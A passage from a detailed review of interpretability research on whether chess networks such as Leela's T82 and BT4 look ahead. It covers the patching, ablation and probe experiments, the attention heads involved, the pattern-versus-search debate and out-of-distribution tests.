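3. The program replaces the vector on h4 with the one it saved for h4 after layer 10 in the altered position. The other 63 vectors stay as they are.
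4. The remaining layers run as usual.
5. The program compares the new probability of the knight move with the original one.

If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the vector on h4 must have contained information that differed between the two positions and that T82 needed to choose that move. Repeating the patch for each of the 64 squares in all 15 layers takes 960 passes per puzzle.

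Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in log odds. For a probability p, these are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, or log odds of 0. If patching reduces the log odds by 1.88, the odds fall to e^(−1.88), or about 0.153 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.153 / 1.153, or 13 per cent.

The same reduction has a different effect on the probability when the network starts out more confident:

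| Reduction in log odds | From 50% | From 90% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 1.50 | 18% | 67% | 96% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% | 94% |

A large reduction in log odds therefore doesn't always change the move that T82 plays. If the network gave the knight move a probability of 99 per cent, it would still play that move after a reduction of 1.88. The advantage of log odds is that they also show changes when the network is nearly certain.

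### What patching found on the third ply's square

In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 matters most in the late layers. The effects at h6 and g6 follow from the set-up, because the two positions initially differ only on h6 and the policy output reads the knight move partly from g6. But nothing in the set-up requires h4 to matter, since no piece moves there until the third ply.

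The averages over all the puzzles show the same pattern. Patching the third ply's target square after layer 10 (counting from 0) reduces the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, with a margin of error of 0.04. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered one and the target squares of the first and third plies. These largest effects averaged 0.55. Because the comparison uses the largest of 61 effects, it understates the difference between the third ply's target square and an ordinary square.

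This result shows that T82 relies on information stored on the third ply's target square, but not what that information is. In some puzzles the third ply captures a valuable piece, such as a queen, and the square could matter because of that piece, even if T82 doesn't represent a future move. This explanation would not work for an empty square.

Patching from the altered position into the original tests only whether information is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. Here, that would mean running T82 on the altered position, restoring only h4's vector from the original position, and checking whether the network chose the knight move again. Jenner and colleagues report only the necessity test.

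The two tests can give different answers. Suppose T82 plays the knight move only if one part of the network detects the mate on h4 and another detects that the pawn must capture. Breaking either part would stop the move, but restoring only one would not bring it back. If either part were enough, breaking one would have little effect, and the necessity test could miss both. Patching can therefore understate a square's importance when another part of the network can produce the same move.

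The results also depend on how researchers choose the altered inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different methods and measures can lead to different conclusions, and gave tentative evidence that some kinds of alteration make a model behave abnormally. Jenner and colleagues' altered inputs are legal chess positions, but patching mixes vectors from two positions, and T82 may never have processed such a mixture in training.

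### Why the opponent's reply seems not to matter

If T82 follows the line move by move, the second ply should matter too. In most of the puzzles, the first and second plies have the same target square, so patching cannot separate their effects. When the squares differ, patching the second ply's square has no unusual effect. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the analysis with the same network and puzzles, grouped the puzzles by which plies share a target square, and found no group in which a separate second-ply square had a significant direct effect.

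Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that T82 doesn't need to store much about it. Or removing the reply may not make the first move look any worse. In the example, losing the information that Black can capture the knight should not lower the network's rating of the knight move. Patching only measures how far the rating of the right move falls, so it is poorly suited to detecting how the network represents the opponent's best reply. Cruz's probes could read some information about the reply, which suggests that T82 represents it in a way that patching doesn't capture.

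Starting squares also have little effect. In the example, the information that matters is on h4, where the rook will land, not on d4, where it stands. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. Cruz checked puzzles with several arrangements of starting squares and found no significant effect in any.

### The attention head that links h4 to g6

Information about the rook move has to get from h4 to one of the knight move's squares to affect the knight move. Jenner and colleagues looked for the route by patching the output of each of T82's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

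In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights carries information from the third ply's target square to the first ply's. If the largest weight were chosen at random, this would happen in about 0.02 per cent of puzzles. In the example, this weight carries information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", because it goes from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

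They then tested the connection by ablation, setting only that weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 18. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. It is remarkable that a single weight can matter this much in a network with about 1.5 million attention weights.

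Setting an attention weight to zero means that no information passes between the two squares through this head. For activations in general, zero is often an arbitrary replacement value, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average activation slightly more principled. The comparison with the other 4,095 weights also makes it unlikely that just any interference with L12H12 disrupts the network.

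The timing in the earlier patching results is consistent with L12H12 moving information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square. The third ply's square is important up to about layer 11, and the first ply's square dominates after layer 12. Identifying this route from h4 to the knight move strengthens the case that the information on h4 contributes to the choice of that move.

The route is only part of the explanation, because ablating the weight reduces the log odds by less than 1.5 in most puzzles. Other heads may carry the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models that become active when researchers disable the head that normally does a task. If T82 has backup heads, the ablation understates L12H12's normal role.

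L12H12 also seems to be specialised. Cruz found that patching it had the largest effect, a reduction of 0.73, in three-ply puzzles like the example, where the first two plies share a target square and the third goes elsewhere. In these puzzles, the connection from the third ply's square to the first ply's was especially important when the line ended in checkmate. No single head had a strong effect when the second ply had its own target square, so the example is close to the best case for this mechanism.

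Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments using the value output's probability of winning instead of the policy's probability for the right move. The results were similar, and L12H12 mattered about as much as before. This similarity is expected because the two outputs share almost all of the network, so it adds little independent evidence. The results suggest, however, that the information contributes to T82's general assessment of the position as well as to its choice of move.

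### Knight, bishop and rook heads

Representing a future move is useful only if the network can work out what the move would achieve. In the example, it would have to work out that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues found a group of attention heads that may help it do this.

Many of T82's attention heads connect squares the way a particular piece moves. In a knight head, for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention weights in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They found few queen heads, if any, and suspect that T82 handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads. They left out kings because very few of the puzzles begin with a king move, and pawns because different heads seem to handle their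 moves and captures.

Lin and colleagues found similar structures in BT4, Leela's larger network, using a different method. They trained simplified substitutes for BT4's layers, with many small components, only a few of which are active at once. One component in layer 5 takes information from the player's knight and is active on the squares the knight can reach. Its activity fitted that description in every case they checked, and it was active in 61 per cent of the cases the description covers. A bishop component in layer 8 scored 99 and 86 per cent on the same two measures. These results support the labels that Jenner and colleagues chose by eye, but they concern moves that pieces can make from their current squares, so they don't show that the heads process future moves.

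To test that, Jenner and colleagues stopped the relevant heads from passing on information from the third ply's target square. If the third ply is a rook move to h4, the ablation works as follows:

1. In all 29 rook heads, the program sets to zero every weight that carries information out of h4.
2. It keeps the weights that carry information from h4 to d4, the rook's starting square, so that the network can still represent the move itself.
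3. It leaves the knight and bishop heads unchanged.

This should prevent T82 from computing what the rook would do on h4. The example only illustrates the method, because it ends in checkmate on the third ply. Jenner and colleagues ran the experiment only on puzzles that continue beyond the third ply, where that ply has later consequences to compute.

The ablation reduced the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Ablating the heads for other types of piece, or a random square, had little effect. So T82 depends on information that leaves this square through the heads for this piece.

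The 60 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent for L12H12, because for a rook move this ablation removes about 1,800 weights throughout the network, while the L12H12 ablation removes only one. This ablation also shows less about how the network uses the information. Piece movement heads probably have many simpler functions, such as detecting which pieces are under attack now, and disrupting these may cause some of the damage. The controls rule out general damage, but they do not prove that the lost information was about the consequences of a future move.

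### Reading the rook move from the network

Patching and ablation show which information matters to the output, but not what that information represents. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to read the third ply from T82's vectors. They based its design on L12H12, whose attention weights already pointed to the right square in many puzzles.

The probe takes the first ply's target square, t₁, from T82's own policy output. It then gives every square y a probability of being the third ply's target square, t₃:

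Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c]

Here h(y) is the vector of 768 numbers on square y after a given layer. The learned matrices U and V reduce each vector to 32 numbers. The dot product of the two shorter vectors is a single score, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the example, t₁ is g6. The probe compares the vector on g6 with the vector on each square, and it succeeds if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe then predicts the starting square of the third ply, s₃, in the same way:

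Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [(U′ h(y)) · (V′ h(t₃)) + c′]

Given h4, this probe should give d4 the highest score. It has its own learned matrices, U′ and V′, and its own constant, c′.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest, with separate probes for each layer. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of T82 with random numbers in place of its trained parameters. (They describe the 92 per cent as accuracy for the move in some places and for its target square in others, so it isn't clear how many errors the second step adds.)

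The random copy is an important control because a probe can sometimes solve a task by itself. Guessing among the 64 squares at random would be right less than 2 per cent of the time. The probe on the random copy is right 15 per cent of the time, probably because the vectors still contain some information about where the pieces stand. The difference between that and the 92 per cent for T82 must come from what T82 learned in training. The third ply is also not obvious from simple features of the position, since the weak network assigns it a probability of at most 10 per cent even when it is the next move to play.

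The probe does not show that T82 uses the information, since it could be this accurate even if the third ply played no part in choosing the first. The causal experiments provide evidence that T82 does use it, because changing the vector on the third ply's square, or cutting its connection to the first ply's square, often makes the right move less likely. Together, the probe and the experiments are strong evidence that T82 represents the third ply in many of these puzzles and uses that information to choose its move. They do not show whether it works out the line or recognises a familiar pattern that spans several moves.

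### Where the evidence is weaker

All the effects are weaker in the 17 per cent of puzzles where the first two plies land on different squares. Most of the experiments still show the same pattern, but L12H12 is the exception. In these puzzles, ablating the weight that connects the third ply's square to the first ply's does less damage than ablating the head's other 4,095 weights, so the head may have a different function there. Jenner and colleagues speculate that the mechanisms they found may be specialised for sacrifices. If so, the averages over all the puzzles overstate how well they explain T82's play in general, because the puzzle selection made these sacrifices much more common.

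Even among the selected puzzles, the third ply's square is not always important. Jenner's post says that the effect appears in "a striking fraction" of them. The experiments also don't cover quiet positions or the many puzzles that the weak network can solve. The first version of the paper calls the findings an "existence proof", which is a good description because they establish that some kind of look-ahead occurs but not how often T82 relies on it.

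Another limitation is that they studied only puzzles T82 solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* has since tested 8,648 puzzles in which one of T82's intermediate layers favours the right move but the network ends up playing the wrong one. A probe still predicted the third ply of the correct line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on a new set of 23,601 solved puzzles. Ablating the single weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. These mechanisms therefore also operate in some puzzles that T82 gets wrong, and the network can represent the correct line without playing it.

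The experiments follow the principal variation only to the third ply and do not test for internal search. Jenner strongly suspects that T82 sometimes compares several lines, but the group had only anecdotal evidence and could not turn it into systematic experiments.

Jenner and colleagues also do not explain how the look-ahead works. They identified a square that holds important information, a head that moves it and a group of heads that may work out its consequences. They did not find out how the information about the rook move reaches h4, or how T82 selects that move over other possible moves. Jenner was surprised that they could find evidence of look-ahead without understanding much of the network's algorithm.

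## How far ahead does the network look, and along how many lines?

Cruz extended Jenner and colleagues' T82 experiments to the fifth and seventh plies, then looked for signs that the network considers a second line. Lin and colleagues studied BT4 and traced the computation behind each of its candidate moves.

### Sorting puzzles by their squares

T82 seems to process a line differently when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so Cruz sorts puzzles by where the pieces land. The first ply's target square is numbered 1, each new square gets the next number, and a repeated square keeps its number. In the knight sacrifice, the knight lands on g6, the pawn takes it there and the rook lands on h4, so the puzzle belongs to set 112. If Black's reply had landed on a different square from both White moves, the set would be 123. In set 11223, the player loses a piece on one square, loses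 another on a second square and then moves to a third.

The three-ply and five-ply puzzles come from Jenner and colleagues' collection. For the seventh ply, Cruz gathered about 2,200 more puzzles with a looser filter, which accepted puzzles where the weak network gave the first move a probability of up to 20 per cent.

### The fifth and seventh plies

Cruz concludes that T82 can process information "up to seven moves ahead". These are plies, counting the move T82 has to choose as the first. The seventh ply is the player's fourth move, so a chess player would call this looking four moves deep.

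Patching the fifth ply's target square lowers the log odds of the right first move in most of the five-ply sets. The size of the effect depends on how the last three plies are arranged, and the third ply shows the same ordering. In this table, A, B and C stand for different squares:

| Last three plies | Three-ply set | Five-ply set | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC: the opponent captures on A, and the player moves to C | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
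| ABC: all three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC: the opponent moves to C, and the player captures there | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The ACC effect may be weak because the last move simply captures a piece that has just arrived, and T82 could find that capture once the position is on the board.

For the seventh ply, the ordering holds only partly, and patching has a small effect in most sets. Cruz considers this ply close to the limit of how far T82 can look ahead. The probe results also point to a limit. Accuracy falls with each further move by the player, and in set 1123456 the seventh-ply probe does only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random weights. Cruz plots these accuracies without giving exact figures, but the seventh-ply accuracy is clearly below the 92 per cent that Jenner and colleagues report for the third ply.

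The choice of puzzles may explain some of this weakness. The seven-ply collection requires T82 to give the right move a probability of at least 50 per cent on the first three plies, but not on later ones. In some of these puzzles, T82 might have played a different seventh ply, and a probe for the official move would then miss what the network represents.

In set 12345, probes identify the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, generally best after layer 13. But Cruz found that patching a separate target square for either of the opponent's replies (moves two and four) has no significant direct effect.

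The fourth ply is also harder to read than the fifth, which is odd if the network plays out the line in order. Cruz takes this as a sign that T82 represents the opponent's moves less directly or with less certainty. The choice of puzzles could instead explain it, because the filter requires only the opponent's first reply to be obvious. By the fourth ply the opponent may have several reasonable moves, and the player's move at the fifth ply may be the same against all of them.

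### How the attention heads divide the work

L12H12, the head that carries information from h4 to g6 in the example, also carries information from the squares of later plies. In set 11223, it carries information from the fifth ply's square to the first and third plies' squares. In a few seven-ply sets, it plays a small role in carrying information from the seventh ply's square to the first ply's square.

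According to Cruz, L12H12 responds to a pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. The pattern AAC may cover plies 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, and when it occurs twice, as in 11223, the later occurrence often takes precedence. This is plausible because an attention head applies the same query and key calculation to every pair of squares. If T82 encodes a sacrifice and its follow-up the same way throughout a line, one head can connect them at any stage.

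The rule has exceptions. In set 12334, the last three plies form the pattern AAC, so L12H12 should carry information mainly from the fifth ply's square, but it carries information from the third ply's square instead. In set 12344, L12H12 behaves in a way the rule doesn't cover. Cruz also derived the rule from these same puzzles, so the sets that fit it are weaker evidence than correct predictions on new puzzles would be.

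Another head, L12H17, matters in five-ply puzzles but hardly at all in three-ply ones. It also carries information from the third ply's square to the first's, particularly when the fifth ply returns to the first square, as in 11231. L13H3 has a similar but smaller role in sets such as 11223 and 11233. This division between heads is only approximate. For example, patching L12H17 strongly affects set 11222, although that set does not fit Cruz's description of the puzzles where the head matters.

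Unlike L12H12, L12H17 matters more in lines that don't end in checkmate. Cruz infers that T82 has mechanisms specific to checkmate. This would make sense, since a mating line can justify giving up any amount of material, but it also means results from mating puzzles may not apply to other positions.

### A test with two lines

To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz looked for three-ply puzzles in which the network gives two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each. T82 also had to assign high probabilities to the continuations of both lines. The first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares so that patching could separate their effects. Cruz excluded checkmates because T82 seems to treat them differently. Only 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

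A Lichess puzzle has only one correct move, and one of the two lines has to be the official solution, so the other move is normally a mistake. Cruz's description of the two moves as about equally good therefore means that T82 is about equally likely to choose either.

Line A is the likelier line, and line B is the other. The altered position must spoil both lines, and Cruz then patches one square at a time. Patching the target square of B's first ply consistently raises the odds of A's first ply, and patching the target square of B's third ply often does too. The same holds with the lines reversed. The published patching results cover four sets of puzzles, containing 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. Cruz plots the effects without listing their sizes. They are smaller than in puzzles with one line, largely because T82's probability is already split between the two lines. They seem strongest in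 the sets where L12H12 is most active.

The result shows that the choice of a first move depends on what could happen two plies later in each line. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the move probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose T82 gives A and B 45 per cent each and other moves 10 per cent. If patching lowers only B's raw score by 1, A's probability rises to 63 per cent and its log odds rise by 0.73, although A's raw score is unchanged. The network could therefore compute the two scores entirely separately until the policy output turns them into probabilities. Measuring the raw scores would show whether a patch that lowers B's score also changes A's.

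The computations for different lines seem mostly separate in these puzzles, because L12H12 carries information from the third ply's square to the first's within each line and hardly at all between lines. But in handmade positions where two different first moves both force mate in two, Cruz found that L12H12 also connected the third ply of one line with the first ply of the other. Cruz found no such position among the Lichess puzzles and suggests that they may be extremely rare in play. Their absence from the puzzles is weak evidence of this, because the rule that a puzzle has only one correct move would exclude them. There were only a few handmade positions, and T82 did not always find a mate in them.

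Jenner described a related trial in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024). In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating sequence, disturbing one of them left T82's evaluation high, while disturbing both made it fall sharply. The network behaved as if either route were enough to win, as minimax would when the player can choose the better of two moves. The evaluation is a single judgement of the position, so probabilities that add up to 100 per cent can't explain this result. But Jenner's group tried it only once, never published it and had no reliable way to find many suitable puzzles.

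### Breaking BT4 into readable features

Patching a whole square shows that something on it matters, but the vector on that square may encode many things at once. The simplified layers that Lin and colleagues trained for BT4 are meant to separate them. For the small sub-network that processes each square, the substitute takes the square's vector x and computes

z = Top-30(Wx + b)

The substitute computes 16,384 numbers, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each number is the activity of one feature, and the substitute rebuilds the layer's output by adding up a fixed vector for each active feature. A second kind of substitute does the same for attention. Each of its features takes one number from every square and passes a weighted sum of them to another square.

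Because so few features are active at once, a researcher can work out what one detects by looking at the positions where it is most active. One feature in layer 6 marks pieces that the player's pawns can capture, and this description was correct in 97 per cent of the cases where the feature was active. Descriptions of tactical features are less reliable. A feature for the opponent's threats of checkmate with the queen fitted its description only 67 per cent of the time. Three chess players rated the features' consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's ordinary units averaged 2.05.

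To find the features behind a move, Lin and colleagues remove one feature at a time from BT4's residual stream and measure the change in the move's probability. They then connect the most influential features into a "reasoning pathway" for that move, based on how much removing an earlier feature changes a later one. The substitutes miss up to about 40 per cent of the variation in some layers' outputs, so a pathway may leave out part of the computation. The interventions still change the original network, so the measured effects are on BT4 itself.

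One pathway is for the same sacrifice as in the earlier example, knight to g6 followed by rook to h4. It includes features for the black pawn's defence of g6 and the rook's attack on h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 that moves information about the attack back to g6. This supports Jenner and colleagues' account in a different network with a different method, though only in a single position.

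### A checkmate that BT4 missed

In another position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent for a queen capture on d7. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from reaching h7. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts and tested them.

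| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying the bishop's control to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of these features | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for the rook's defence onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The last two rows are surprising, because the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues argue that it makes White's position look secure, which leads BT4 to choose a cautious move and miss the win. They tested two links in this explanation. Suppressing a feature associated with the queen being protected raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and making g7 look vulnerable lowered the probability of the pawn capture there by 3.2 points. Removing the g2 pawn raised the mate's probability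 by 63 points. The experiments therefore show convincingly that the pawn causes the mistake, but explain only a small part of how.

The mate comes on the first ply, so this case isn't evidence of look-ahead. It does show that BT4 combines information about attackers and defenders, and that this can still lead to the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that T82 can likewise represent a winning line without playing it.

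### Are candidate moves computed in parallel?

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves across many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each move and three measures:

- **Overlap** is the number of features the two pathways share, divided by the number of different features in both together.
- **Cohesion** is the average change in a later feature when an earlier feature *in the same pathway* is removed.
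- **Coupling** is the average change in a later feature when an earlier feature *in the other pathway* is removed.

If BT4 computes its candidate moves in parallel, overlap and coupling should be low and cohesion high. These are the results for overlap:

| Positions | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Confident (the top two probabilities differ by at least 80 points) | 1.63% |
| Confused (they differ by at most 20 points) | 8.39% |
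| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% |

An overlap of 7.05 per cent means that the two moves, with 100 features each, share about 13. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1 per cent and coupling was 1.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about different moves in parallel.

The confident positions give the clearest separation but are the least useful for this question. If the top two probabilities differ by at least 80 points, the second move can't have more than 10 per cent, so it is barely a candidate. Lin and colleagues mostly analyse moves above 25 per cent because the results for less probable moves are noisier. Overlap is five times as high in the confused positions, where BT4's top moves are closer in probability, but it's still low.

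BT4's design also encourages separate pathways, because the policy output scores each move from its start and destination squares. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features gather on those squares in the later layers. Two moves by the same piece have the same start square, which also explains why they share the most features.

### Do parallel pathways amount to internal search?

Parallel pathways aren't enough for internal search, which also requires the network to compare where different lines lead. A network that scored each move with a separate heuristic, without representing any later ply, could also have low overlap, high cohesion and low coupling.

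Cruz's two-line experiment comes closer to showing that the network compares lines, because it connects later plies to the choice between two first moves. If T82 scored each line by where it leads and the policy output then favoured the higher score, that would be a small internal search, two lines wide and three plies deep, even if the comparison happened only at the output. But there is no evidence that the scores reflect how the lines end. Jenner told Filan that his group's experiments cannot distinguish a network that evaluates each candidate move by its consequences from one that starts with a desirable checkmate and works back to the move that prepares it. The second kind would look ahead but wouldn't necessarily compare lines.

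Research on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, shows that evidence of a plan inside a network is separate from evidence that the network searches for one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a network's internal plan controlled its actions and improved with more computation. It also concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied the same type of network and found signs that it extends and evaluates several plans in parallel, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

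In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to identify part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. The network's connections encode how each action changes a position, and they extend a plan one step at a time. When a plan runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the plan and erases the last few steps, so that an alternative can replace them. Researchers have not yet found a comparable mechanism in a chess network. They would need to show how T82 or BT4 extends a line by one ply and what happens inside the network when the opponent has a good reply.

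## Is this look-ahead, or recognition of patterns that span several moves?

Jenner and colleagues argued that T82 looks ahead, because evidence from patching, attention heads and a probe suggests that it uses information about the third ply. A critic who commented on their forum post accepted the results but not the conclusion. The critic suspected that the network has learned a great many patterns that span several moves, and that it has no general procedure for working out where a line leads.

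### The multi-move pattern hypothesis

The critic used the knight sacrifice on g6 to explain how this might happen. Early in training, the network learns that the sacrifice is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It then gradually learns the exceptions. For example, a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4. Eventually the pattern has enough conditions to be right in almost every position of this kind.

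Such a network would need to track whether the rook can use h4. Patching h4 would therefore damage its play, an attention head might carry the information from h4 to g6, and a probe could learn to read the rook move. The critic argued that these methods cannot separate the two explanations even in principle, because they show that the network has the information but not how it got it.

A network like this could still count as looking ahead in the sense used so far, since it uses information about a future move to choose the present one. To look ahead in the critic's stricter sense, the network would have to predict a move, work out the resulting position and assess it, using the same procedure in every position.

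The difference would matter in a position with a defence that never occurred in training. Suppose no training game contained a piece blocking the rook's checkmate. The network may still have learned from other positions how bishops move and how pieces block checks. A general procedure would combine these facts and find the bishop's retreat to h6. A stored pattern would have no exception for the bishop, so the network would play the sacrifice and lose a knight.

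Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between these extremes. A network might learn about the blocked checkmate only for a rook on h4, for a rook anywhere on the h-file, for rooks on any file, or for bishops as well. Each step makes the mechanism more general, but pattern recognition does not obviously become look-ahead at any of them. Jenner placed Leela's network somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention head matters across a wide range of positions. This shows that T82 has a fairly general way of moving information about the third ply, but its earlier layers could still use many separate patterns to produce that information.

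The two extremes lead to different predictions:

| | Stored patterns | General procedure |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations | The network fails if training lacked the tactic or a crucial exception | The network succeeds if the line is short enough |
| Longer lines | Familiarity matters more than length | Longer lines are harder, up to some limit |
| Confidence | The network may find the right move without rating the position as winning | The network rates the position as winning once it finds the mate |

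The critic suggested a thought experiment to distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one tactical theme out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could follow its own moves to the final position and recognise the mate. The critic expected the network to play the right moves without predicting the mate, as it would if it relied on patterns. Jenner thought the network would probably predict the mate anyway if the theme was narrow, particularly if the two outputs shared most of their layers. A correct prediction would therefore not be clear evidence of look-ahead.

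### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, the critic published a related test that needed no new training. If Leela's policy output chooses the first move of a mating line because the network has found the mate, the value output should also estimate a high chance that White wins.

The test used problems from the website of Schwalbe, a German association for chess composition. Composers invent these positions and usually try to make the solution hard to guess, so they look unlike positions from ordinary games. The critic started with 193,704 problems, removed those with invented rules and checked the rest with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White has several winning moves and the difficulty is to find the fastest mate, which Leela's network never learned to do. The critic therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were forced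 mates in fewer than ten moves.

The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, and did better on longer mates than on shorter ones. Its average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40 per cent for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30 per cent for those it failed. When White was far enough behind in material, the average fell to zero even in solved problems.

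The low confidence is the strongest part of this evidence. An average of 40 per cent could include some problems that the network rated as certain wins, but the critic also compared the full distributions and found little difference between solved and failed problems. The network therefore probably had not found the mate in most of the problems it solved. However, the value output may have been unreliable here, because it was trained on ordinary games, in which a player who is far behind in material nearly always loses.

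The result for depth is harder to interpret. The critic pointed out that short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make interesting. Many of the mates were also longer than any look-ahead found in T82. A mate in four ends on the seventh ply, where Cruz found only weak effects, so there is little reason to expect the network to look ahead to the end of a mate in eight. But a mate in two ends on the third ply, and the network was no more confident about the short mates than about the long ones.

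Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. The original study used only puzzles that a weak network failed, so T82's success was better evidence that it had detected the tactic. Jenner predicted that patching would have smaller effects on the critic's problems, that the weak network would give the right first moves a fair amount of probability, and that Leela's network would often go wrong later in the solution. Jenner thus defends the results on the selected puzzles but concedes that a correct first move can be poor evidence of look-ahead.

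The critic, too, had considered using a weaker network to remove easy problems, but expected people to object that this would select positions such networks are bad at and then show that a larger network is also bad at them. Jenner and colleagues avoided this objection by keeping only puzzles that T82 solves with high probability.

The two partly agreed. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but accepted that it might sometimes help. Jenner thought this conclusion was too strong because the problems were so unusual, but found it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of the network's strength. Jenner also expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Jenner had already said in the comments on Jenner and colleagues' post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random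 positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

Jenner and the critic still disagreed about whether pattern recognition and search differ in kind. The critic expected a network that had learned a real search algorithm to need much less stored knowledge, and proposed retraining Leela's network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, because a general search procedure should adapt to these quickly, while patterns from competitive games should help little. Jenner expected the network to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition, so this experiment might not settle the question either.

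### Positions unlike any in training

A more controlled way to test generalisation is to remove a type of position from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move in the ChessBench positions. They first removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise only after a pawn promotes.

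They then tested the network on the missing types of position and on some stranger ones. They let it choose from every move in chess notation, including illegal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move | Whole puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | — |
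| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | — |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | — |
| Shuffled starting positions (Fischer random chess) | 96.5% | 22.7% | — |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | — |

The network had learned the rules in a general form. In the puzzles of the removed types, it made only four illegal moves, each time by moving a pinned piece and exposing its own king. Its tactical skill also carried over well. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, the gap of 4.1 percentage points in whole puzzles solved could be due to chance.

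The other figures for move quality are harder to interpret because a good move often differs from Stockfish's first choice. A starting position has many reasonable moves, and a player with three queens may have many winning ones. The positions full of knights and rooks are an extreme case, but even there the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 per cent of the time. Mészáros and colleagues count this as a failure.

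The loss of skill is clearer in complete games. In standard chess, the network rated 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2, one of its weakest settings. In Fischer random chess, it rated 124 points below the same opponent, a relative loss of about 240 points. Ruoss and colleagues had found a drop of about 500 points for their smallest network. On Lichess, the new network's rating was about the same in both kinds of chess (1550 and 1571), perhaps because its opponents, who included humans, also rely on familiar openings.

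Mészáros and colleagues also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network made legal moves 96 per cent of the time but finished last, behind five weak versions of an engine that searches. It still won 76 of its 500 games. (The paper gives 76 as its wins with Black alone, but the table of results implies 31 with White and 45 with Black.)

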